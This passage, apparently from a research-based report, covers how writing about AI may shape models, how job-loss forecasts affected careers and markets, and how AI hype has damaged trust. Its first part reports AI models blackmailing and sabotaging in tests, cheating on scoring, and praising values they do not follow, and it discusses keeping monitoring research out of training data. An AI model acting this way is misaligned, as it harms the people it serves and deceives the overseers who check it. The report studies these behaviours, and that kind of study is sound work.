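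Several experiments support this conclusion. Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training on a smaller model and found that the misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Post-training did not seem to be causing the problem, though it did little to solve it. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves more than how any AI should behave.

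The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations directly. They trained it on fiction about admirable AI characters and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of this material was about blackmail, but training on a large set of it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted when the researchers later trained models by reward.

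By comparison, when the researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

These results are good evidence that pretraining left the model with bad expectations and that post-training failed to correct them, but they do not show which texts the expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction. In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) later reported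 that Anthropic thought it had found the reason for the behaviour, which was fiction about AI.

To test that belief, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without such text and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The success of stories about admirable AI doesn't establish the cause, because they might help by showing the model what to do in situations that its safety training missed, whatever it had read before. Many of the stories that helped were about ordinary difficult conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure why the stories worked.

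Writing about people could also explain the blackmail. A character who faces destruction and discovers an enemy's affair belongs in a thriller, where human characters often blackmail each other. Turner's essay drew a similar objection. It had cited evidence that a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, strongly influenced a model's preference for avoiding shutdown. One reader replied by pointing to the next most influential passage, which suggested that the model would have learned about self-preservation without any fiction about AI.

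### How much survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Tice and colleagues' experiment on a commercial scale. OpenAI used the experiment's documents about AI behaving badly in training a model similar to o4-mini, one of its 2025 models. The model became less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training, in which developers reward the model for solving hard problems.

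The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic that had a similar outcome. Researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude constantly cheats on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they are scored, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The first version cheated more, but the cheating fell steeply after any post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

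The AI Futures Project has a stake in the matter because it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. The question about designing a successor comes from that scenario. The group argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and points out that Claude 4 behaves like the helpful assistant its makers wanted and hardly at all like the Terminator. That is true of ordinary conversations, but Claude 4 models also resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, where the situation was unlike anything in their safety training.

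Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked more closely at what happens when early reading and later training conflict. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents, 190 million tokens in all, about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, while others read about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer, so the examples could not teach them which approach to follow.

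When the researchers tested the models on cases where the two approaches led to different choices, the models mostly followed the approach they had read about earlier. Models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and models that had read about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the practice stage after changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour the opposite approach. The model that had read about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time, and the model that had read about cheap crews chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

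However, the model that had mostly abandoned the charter still praised it in conversation about as much as before. Developers therefore cannot rely on asking a model about its values to predict how it will behave.

The experiment used one simple invented world, and in most cases the researchers trained only one model for each comparison. They also expect leading companies to have better methods. Still, other work suggests a similar effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI with concern for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassion, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40%, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 3 Flash model on documents about good character and then on sample chats, and reported that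 the chats made the traits hold up in new situations.

These experiments suggest that text about AI in a model's training data matters most where later training gives the model little or no guidance. A few relevant examples in later training can outweigh an enormous amount of earlier text. Harm from public discussion is therefore more likely in unusual situations that developers did not foresee than in ordinary use, which they train for heavily. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, even Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

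### Filtering, adding good examples or writing less

One response is for people to write less about how AI might misbehave. *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues for this, at least for new and severe dangers. It cites Anthropic's experiment on cheating, in which general statements that Claude often cheats changed the model even without instructions on how to cheat. It also acknowledges that secrecy has serious drawbacks.

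A single author has very little influence on a model. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of text about AI behaving badly to pretraining, the equivalent of a million essays of 5,000 tokens each. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6 points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. After post-training, the model behaved better than the unfiltered one. The AI Futures Project calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean", which seems right for most texts. A famous story that thousands of websites quote and discuss has more influence, and a text about a particular model might too, if later versions of that model learn it as a description of themselves.

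Silence would also deprive people of warnings. One reader of Turner's essay argued that writing about misalignment could hardly have been a mistake. If such text doesn't harm models, at worst it wasted some time, and if ordinary human writing does make models dangerous, somebody has to tell developers. In the reader's view, the text is a mistake only if models would have been safe without it, and it is too late to keep stories of dangerous AI out of the training data because works like *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist.

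This argument doesn't account for the possibility that each additional text makes things slightly worse. It also depends on developers acting on the warnings. Turner added a note to the essay advising people to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", but conceded in the replies that public discussion will do some harm if the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about it.

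Developers can remove the text themselves before they train a model. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering hardly affected general ability, with an average score on seven standard tests of 0.48 for the filtered model and 0.49 for the unfiltered one. The greater drawback is that a model trained on almost no text about AI going wrong would be worse at explaining the risks to people who ask and at helping researchers make other AI systems safe. Developers must also filter the text before pretraining starts, so they would have to retrain from scratch any model already trained on it.

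Adding good examples worked better than filtering and does not require training a new model. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the examples only at the end. After post-training, models trained on good examples throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were good examples, did so 15.2% of the time. Training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. If chip time is proportional to the amount of text, the extra billion tokens took about 40 hours, not counting what it took to write the examples.

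The good examples lowered average test scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. A contributor to the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggested that they could also do harm, because a model might come to recognise them as artificial and take this into account when it reasons about its own training, though no experiment has shown this. Baines and colleagues' results raise the more practical concern that a little contrary material in post-training may undo the benefit, so developers need to make both stages of training encourage the same behaviour.

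Developers can therefore reduce the risk most easily. A company can add training examples in days and test whether they worked, while an author who stays silent loses human readers and changes the model too little to measure.

There may be a better case for removing a narrower kind of text. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes keeping research on how developers detect and stop misaligned systems out of training data, because a misaligned model could use it to avoid detection. Tice and colleagues also think selective filtering may make sense here, such as removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. In Bostrom's terms this is a data hazard, except that the reader who might misuse the information is a model. Websites that publish such research can ask the programs that collect training data not to visit, and can limit how many pages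 they download. Neither measure is foolproof, but both leave the research available to human readers.

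## Forecasts of job loss and their effects on careers and markets

Forecasts that AI will take people's jobs can do harm before AI replaces anyone, because careers, payrolls and share prices depend on what people expect. A student who believes that a profession is about to disappear may train for another one. An employer who expects software to do some of the work next year may dismiss staff this year, and an investor who expects a company to lose its customers may sell its shares today. If the forecast is wrong, or right but twenty years early, they may have given up a career, staff or shares unnecessarily. Some of these decisions are harder to reverse than others. An investor can buy the shares back the next day, but a doctor who trained in the wrong specialty has lost years.

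### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "Godfather of AI", told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

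Medical students took such forecasts seriously. Reeder and Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 American medical schools between February and April 2020 for *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* (2022). The table, based on figures in Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*, compares how students ranked radiology with how they would have ranked it if AI had not influenced them.

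| Rank given to radiology | Without the influence of AI | With the influence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21.4% | 17.7% |
| Second | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Third | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Fourth or below | 22.7% | 20.5% |

The drop from 21.4% to 17.7% means that AI put off about one in six of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first. If the percentages refer to the whole sample, that is about 17 people.

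Atalay, Baird and colleagues surveyed students at a single institution in 2017 and 2021 for *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Residency Selection by Medical Students* (2022). Of 532 students, 23% would not consider diagnostic radiology because they thought it would limit their job prospects, according to Health Imaging's *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology*. The survey covered other new technologies as well as AI.

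Lee concluded that AI "is deterring U.S. medical students from applying to radiology", according to Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology*. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the students reported preferences, which they could still change before they applied, and had to guess what they would have wanted in a world without AI.

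It is also unclear how much of the discouragement came from public forecasts. Students who had heard about AI from relatives, other students or radiologists were more likely to lower their ranking of radiology. Some of those people may have been repeating Hinton, while others may have been describing software they had used. Students with some education in AI were more likely to consider the specialty. *Changes in Radiology Due to Artificial Intelligence That Can Attract Medical Students* (Liu et al., 2023), a commentary, blames "fearmongering" and warns that students who hear only about threats from the media or from doctors in other fields may believe false claims. The commentary was meant to attract students to radiology and did not test where their fears came from.

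### Did the forecast cause the shortage of radiologists?

Ten years after Hinton's speech, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists but still too few. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. But even a correct forecast about image analysis would not have justified the career advice. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also made scans cheaper and faster to produce, which has increased demand for them.

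Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that hype about AI may discourage students and worsen the shortage of radiologists. But radiology is one of the most competitive specialties in American medicine, so training programmes can usually replace an applicant who loses interest, and the number of radiologists would not necessarily fall.

Applications can even rise while forecasts are driving people away. Suppose that 2,000 students a year would normally apply for 1,000 places. The specialty then becomes more attractive for other reasons, so that 2,500 would apply if nobody had made the forecast. The forecast puts off one in six of them, which leaves 2,083 applicants. Applications have gone up, all 1,000 places are still full, and the forecast has nevertheless deterred 417 people. (These numbers are invented.)

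Health Imaging's *Are misconceptions about radiology deterring medical students from the specialty?* describes an August 2023 survey of more than 400 medical students. Among those interested in radiology, 85.6% cited its work-life balance and 83.5% its impact on patient care as attractions.

The timing also counts against blaming the forecast. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so even students who were in their final year when Reeder and Lee surveyed them were unlikely to qualify before 2025. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had health insurance. The workforce grew by about 10% in ten years, and would have struggled to keep up with demand even if every student had ignored Hinton.

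Hinton's advice could still have contributed if hospitals followed it and offered fewer training places than they otherwise would have. Growth of 10% does not rule this out, since the workforce might have grown faster without the forecast. But showing this would require evidence that hospitals held back places because of AI, which the student surveys cannot provide.

The students who changed their minds may have lost very high pay and a career they would have preferred. In a competitive specialty, somebody else got each place and its salary. Patients lose only if the replacements are worse at the job or places go unfilled.

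The effect of forecasts on students is harder to isolate in computer science than in radiology. The number of radiologists was growing while students worried, so mass layoffs cannot explain their fear. But a student who avoids programming in 2026 may have read an alarming forecast or may know recent graduates who cannot find work. Vivek Haldar, a software engineer who writes about AI, notes that advertisements for software engineers have risen sharply since mid-2025, but that research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on how many people work in such jobs suggests a very different job market. A fall in computer science enrolment would therefore not show that forecasts had scared students away. To separate the two causes, a researcher could randomly assign forecasts to applicants who face the same job market and then track what they choose to study.

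### Layoffs ahead of the technology

Workers can lose their jobs because an employer believed a forecast. In a Duke University survey of 750 chief financial officers, 44% planned AI-related job cuts in 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026). These plans would mean about 502,000 lost jobs, compared with 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. The ninefold increase is doubtful because it compares an estimate based on plans with a count of past layoffs. John Graham, who directs the survey, said that the productivity gains executives see are still "more of a wish than a realized fact".

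Other surveys suggest that many companies are cutting jobs before they know what AI can do for them. Tom's Hardware reports that the consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 53% of chief executives thought it too early to judge the return on their AI investments, up from 41% a year before, and that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or testing AI. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns, according to Angelo (2026).

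None of this shows that public forecasts caused the cuts. A company may dismiss people because AI already does their work, because it needs money to buy AI, or because it hired too many people and would rather blame technology than its own planning. In the last case, the company uses talk about AI as an excuse for cuts it would have made anyway. Public discussion causes a layoff only if the employer acts on an expectation it would not otherwise have had. An executive who has read the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years has probably also watched demonstrations of AI products and seen the results of the company's own trials.

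Gartner's result is some evidence that AI had not already taken over the work, since companies that no longer needed the staff should have saved money. However, the savings may take longer to appear, and a company's existing troubles may cause both the job cuts and the poor returns.

Premature layoffs may also prevent the gains employers hope for. In an article for Fortune (2026), a researcher describes an analysis of millions of job reviews, thousands of company financial reports, and hundreds of announcements of layoffs and AI investments. According to the analysis, layoffs attributed to AI worsened employees' feelings about the technology, and those feelings were among the strongest predictors of how productive companies were when they used AI. But the companies that laid people off may have differed from the others in ways that also made their staff unhappy.

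If an employer dismisses a worker because of a mistaken forecast of automation, no machine takes over the job and the work goes undone. The employer may hire again six months later, but this does not recover the output lost in between.

### The Citrini essay and the market

Citrini's essay of February 2026, written with Alap Shah, extended the idea of job loss to the whole economy. It is written as a memo from June 2028 describing a scenario in which companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 38%. People who used to earn high salaries can no longer pay their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because customers can build their own software. Output grows, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary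 consumers, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

The best evidence that the essay moved the market on Monday 23 February is that companies it named fell more than the S&P 500, which lost 1%. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard lost 4% or more, according to The Edge Singapore. General bad news probably would not have hit Visa four times as hard as the average large company.

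But investors had plenty of other news to react to.

| News | When it came out | Where it would probably hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump raises new tariffs from 10% to 15% | Saturday 21 February | The whole market |
| Citrini essay | Sunday 22 February | Companies named in the essay |
| Anthropic's post on COBOL | Monday 23 February | IBM and similar companies |
| Blue Owl, a large lender to software companies, limits withdrawals | The previous week | Investment firms |

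That day's Associated Press report, Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), listed tariffs first and fears about AI second, and did not mention Citrini. It linked a 9.8% fall in shares of the security company CrowdStrike to a new Anthropic tool that finds weaknesses in software.

COBOL is an old programming language that many banks and insurers still depend on. TheStreet Pro reports that Anthropic announced its Claude Code tool could automate the early stages of modernising COBOL systems and might cut the work from years to quarters. IBM earns high profits from maintaining such systems, and its shares fell 13.1%, their worst day since 2000. *Stock Market Update*, a daily summary of trading, attributed the fall to this news. Little of that loss counts as harm from discussion, because the announcement described an actual product, and investors would have found out about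 it anyway once IBM's customers started using it.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) roughly separates the effect of the COBOL news from other influences on share prices. It uses an event study, which estimates how a share would normally have moved and attributes the remaining movement to the news. The estimate was based on a benchmark of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, eight companies that sell services for old computer systems did 6.4% worse than the benchmark implied, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies did 2.6% worse.

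The larger fall among the service companies suggests that the COBOL news had an effect of its own. That news does not explain the fall among banks and insurers, which should benefit if modernising their systems becomes cheaper. The essay might explain it, since Citrini had named American Express and Capital One, both in that group, but so might tariffs or worries about lending. The study cannot detect any loss that the benchmark companies shared, and the paper describes its results as exploratory.

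The timing of the market's moves that day does not establish their cause either. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before fears about AI hit software companies and then financial ones. The tariff news and the essay were both public by then. Investors may have needed the morning to read the long essay, or may have been reacting to something newer.

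Investors were already nervous before Citrini's essay appeared. By 6 February, software shares in the S&P 500 had dropped nearly 30% from their October peak (Fortune, 2026). On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the index fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, said that the essay had set off investors who were already worried, and that he would not have made it free had he known shares would react (Oninvest).

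The essay therefore probably caused part of the fall in the share prices of the companies it named. How much it contributed to the fall in the whole market is unknown.

### The rebuttal and the recovery

In a reply published that week, the large trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, that advertisements for software engineers were up 11% in a year, and that the share of people using AI daily at work was surprisingly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so AI that improves rapidly will not necessarily replace workers at the same speed. Mass replacement would also require far more computing power. Rising demand would increase the price of that power, and people would remain cheaper for some tasks.

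Citadel argues from national accounting that output cannot keep growing while total spending collapses, because everything an economy produces has a buyer. If wages fall and consumers buy less, investment, government spending or exports must rise for output to keep growing. In Citadel's view, a lasting slump would require companies to replace nearly all workers, governments to do little to help, and most profits to go uninvested.

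This is a good argument against the essay's most extreme claim, but it does not show that workers would be fine. The accounts would balance even if companies spent all the extra income on data centres. Lichtenberg mentions a precedent, the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. Also, Citadel's figures describe early 2026, while the essay is about 2028.

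*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) formally models a similar crisis. In its simulations, rapid AI adoption can reduce demand enough to cause a crisis, but quick and large transfers of money to households can fully offset the loss. The paper also lists evidence that would count strongly against the scenario by 2028: wages in exposed occupations keeping up with the average, new kinds of jobs appearing at least as fast as in earlier waves of automation, prices falling faster than wages, and no unusual rise in loan defaults in exposed sectors.

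Share prices partly recovered long before anyone could check those predictions. On Tuesday 24 February the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss (Choe, 2026, *The AI love-hate trade roars*), which left it about 0.3% below Friday's close. It fell 0.9% over February (S&P Global, 2026, *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February*). By 11 March, a widely held fund of software shares had risen 14% from its 23 February low (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The fund had fallen 35% from its September peak to that low, so it was still about 26% below the peak.

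The recovery does not prove the essay wrong. Anthropic had presented new tools developed with some of the software companies that investors feared it would destroy, and analysts had raised their profit forecasts. Investors who had bet on falling prices were also buying shares to close those bets. Some fear remained in April, when software shares lost some of their gains after a report that Anthropic was preparing a website design tool, according to The Edge Singapore.

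A small change of opinion could have produced the fall on 23 February, so the fall does not prove that investors panicked. Van Geelen put the probability of the scenario at 10–15%, according to Spoken Goods' summary of a Bloomberg podcast. If investors decided that a 38% loss had become 3 percentage points more likely, it would be reasonable for prices to fall by about 1% (0.03 × 38% = 1.1%), which is roughly how much the market as a whole fell. This is only a rough estimate, because the essay's 38% is measured from an imagined future peak.

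### When a price fall is a loss to society

Much of what investors lose in a short sell-off goes to other investors. IBM closed at $223.38 on Monday and rose 2.7% on Tuesday. Someone who sold at Monday's close and bought back at Tuesday's lost about $6 a share, and whoever took the other side of those trades gained the same amount. The loss may be serious for the seller, but society as a whole lost only the cost of trading.

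Even a lasting fall in a company's share price can reflect a transfer of wealth to its customers. If AI makes it cheaper to modernise COBOL systems, IBM's shareholders lose some future profits, but the banks that pay for the work save money, and the economy as a whole may be better off.

Society loses when wrong prices change what people do outside the market. A company whose shares are too cheap may cancel a useful project because raising money has become harder. Lenders who wrongly believe that software companies will fail may refuse to renew loans to healthy ones. Households that feel poorer may spend less. These effects usually take longer than a day to appear, and the broad market had recovered most of its loss by Tuesday evening.

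The slump in software shares is a more plausible source of such damage because it lasted for months. But the fund's 35% fall took place between September and 23 February, and Citrini's essay was public for only the last of those trading days. Any lasting harm would have to come from forecasts more generally, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of the new AI products that investors were also watching.

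### When a forecast helps

People who publish such forecasts reply that a warning gives people time to prepare. In its preface, Citrini hoped that readers would be better prepared for unlikely disasters (OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). Five days earlier, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had described a possible "jobless boom" that would leave many people "essentially unemployable". He also said that current data pointed to a more gradual change (Lichtenberg, 2026).

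The reply is right that a forecast of job loss can be worth a great deal. Whether it helps a particular person depends on how wrong it is and on whether it changes that person's decision. Suppose that a student would lose $1 million by entering a profession that then collapsed, and that choosing another career costs $200,000 whatever happens. If *p* is the true chance of a collapse, then:

expected gain from switching = *p* × $1,000,000 − $200,000

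Switching is worthwhile if the chance is above 20%. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the student switches whenever they believe it is.

| True chance of collapse | Student's belief before the forecast | Belief after it | Average effect of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% | Loses $100,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | Gains $300,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | None, because the student stays |
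| 10% | 30% | 90% | None, because the student was leaving anyway |

An exaggerated forecast can therefore help, as in the second row, and a slightly exaggerated one can be harmless, as in the third. Forecasts do the most damage when someone who would otherwise have made the right choice reads that an unlikely event is nearly certain. Hinton's "completely obvious" is much more likely to do this than a scenario with a stated probability of 10–15%, if readers notice the probability.

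How much a person loses by avoiding a career because of a forecast depends partly on when the jobs disappear. A doctor who started training in radiology in 2017 would have finished by about 2023, and would have had about 17 years of well-paid work even if AI replaced all radiologists in 2040. In that case, Hinton's advice to avoid radiology would have been wrong for that doctor even though his forecast about the profession came true.

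Forecasts for governments should be judged differently, because governments can sometimes prevent what is forecast. Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, warned that the central bank might not be able to counter job losses caused by AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Her colleague Christopher Waller said the same day that Citrini's report overstated the danger. If Cook is right, elected governments would have to prepare other measures, such as the payments to households in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, and would need early warning to do so. If those measures prevented the crisis, the people who had warned of it would appear to have been wrong.

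## Exaggeration, failed warnings and damaged reputations

When a forecast fails, people may stop trusting whoever made it, and sometimes colleagues who never agreed with it. A common example in histories of AI is Britain in the 1970s, where funding for the field, which was known for extravagant promises, collapsed after a critical report.

### The Lighthill report

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do every job in an organisation. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, cites this as typical of how far early researchers overestimated their methods. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that by the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which had helped pay for the main AI laboratory at Edinburgh, was concerned that the field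 was not delivering what it had promised. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review it.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found some respectable work on automating particular tasks and on modelling the brain, but was much harsher about attempts to connect the two, mainly by building robots that could see, handle objects and solve everyday problems. Lighthill singled out one general cause of disappointment, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows far faster than the size of the problem. A robot with ten possible actions at each step can follow 100 different two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

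That criticism did not depend on what the researchers had promised, but their promises also counted against them. Lighthill considered judging robot research only by its results, but decided it was fair to compare them with early expectations because some people were still making "wild predictions". In 1972 respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He added that published claims had gone further than most researchers expected, so when those claims failed, people who had never believed them were embarrassed too.

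According to an introduction to the report's online edition, the British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Historians give exaggeration only part of the blame. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds that the council steered the supposedly independent report from an early stage. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted a reason to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The laboratory had other problems, and the university had considered moving one of its research groups to another department. Agar quotes an earlier historian, James Fleck, who thought that other departments resented the AI researchers for their light teaching loads and "surfeit of publicity".

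The Lighthill report's influence abroad is even less certain. American funding for machine translation had already largely ended after a critical review in 1966. In 1973, Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. Haigh doubts that AI as a whole shrank. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the report came out and about 3,500 five years later. The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote much of the field's history.

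Exaggeration had also brought in some of the money that the field later lost. Early AI had few products to sell and needed expensive computers, so in Haigh's account it depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. If researchers had promised less, Edinburgh's laboratory might have been smaller to begin with. Hype therefore did less harm to British AI than the full cut in funding suggests, but nobody has worked out how much less.

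### Crying wolf

People who warn about AI could lose credibility in a similar way. In 2023, when prominent scientists, executives and politicians had begun to talk publicly about extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on existential risk, worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. The public was hearing that the danger was close, but he thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. He feared that by 2028 people would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and "that whole 2023 furore" would look a bit silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be reluctant to do so again, just as the real danger was approaching.

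Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought that raising the alarm in 2023 might prove necessary, and advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive.

One reader replied that AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if the most powerful systems were still decades away, so few people would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader disagreed, because people who benefit from an impressive technology may conclude that it is safe. If they turned against AI instead, it might be over lost jobs and misinformation, and the resulting rules might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

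AI's progress in 2026 supports the first reply. Chatbots are now in everyday use, and investors have sold shares in software companies because they fear AI will make the companies' products unnecessary. It would be hard to argue now that the campaigners of 2023 made a fuss about a technology that came to nothing. Gallup's 2026 poll shows that the public has not decided AI is harmless either. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 American elections, and reports that students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies.

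But much of this hostility concerns electricity, water and work, as the second reader expected, so it does not show that people now believe the warnings about extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh's date is still more than a year away, and another few years of useful and mostly harmless AI could make the warnings look foolish.

How much trust a warning should cost its author depends on how confident it was. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaigner understands the danger, and a 50% chance that the campaigner is an alarmist and there is no danger at all. The campaigner gives a probability of catastrophe within five years, and five years pass without one. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new level of trust:

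trust afterwards = 0.5 × (1 − stated probability) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − stated probability) + 0.5]

When a predicted disaster does not happen, trust in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47% if the stated probability was 10%, but to 9% if it was 90%. Listeners who remember only that somebody predicted disaster will not make this distinction, and news reports often leave out the probability. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years for dangerous AI, which ends in 2043, but his confident deadline for AI to replace radiologists has already passed.

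### Claims that sell AI

Exaggeration can also cost buyers and investors money. One example is AI washing, which means falsely claiming that a product uses AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, announced settlements with two investment advisers. According to the SEC, Delphia had claimed to use AI and its clients' data to choose investments but did not have the capabilities it described, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions one of $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

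These sums do not show what clients lost, since a client who chose Delphia for its AI may have earned about as much as any other adviser would have earned them. False claims can also hurt honest sellers. Suppose that a working AI product is worth $100,000 to a buyer, that a quarter of the products on sale are worthless imitations, and that the buyer cannot tell which. The buyer should then pay no more than $75,000. An honest company that needs $80,000 to cover its costs cannot make the sale, even though the buyer would have gained from it. (These numbers are invented.)

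Regulators can punish AI washing because they can check whether a product works as described today, but nobody can check a promise about the distant future this way. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises that AI will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting investment for years because no single disappointment refutes it. The promises are also vague, so a company that fails to deliver general intelligence can point to some other use for its technology, whereas a company whose new form of insulin fails has little room to change its story. The paper analyses statements by people in the industry and does not measure how much money those statements attracted, so it explains how investors could be misled but does not show that they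 were.

Words with two meanings can also protect a speaker from criticism. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives the example of "reasoning", which in a technical paper may mean only that a model writes out intermediate text before its answer. The public hears a claim about thinking, and the company, if criticized, can say it meant only the technical definition. The paper calls this glosslighting and argues that it contributes to hype.

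An experiment by Hou and colleagues found little sign that replacing humanlike descriptions of AI with plainer ones changes what readers believe. Such a change would be expected if humanlike words misled the public by themselves. The result is firmest when the data for language models are combined with those for recommendation systems, such as software that suggests films. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on 7 of 13 measures and was mostly inconclusive on the rest. On one measure, whether readers thought AI would match human teachers, it leaned weakly towards an effect. An earlier study that Hou and colleagues cite also found that humanlike descriptions did not change people's trust in AI systems.

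The experiment compared two accurate descriptions of the same systems, so it provides little evidence about falsehoods like Delphia's. The participants also had no money at stake. Still, the results suggest that critics who want to reduce harm from hype should worry more about false claims than about verbs like "think".

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

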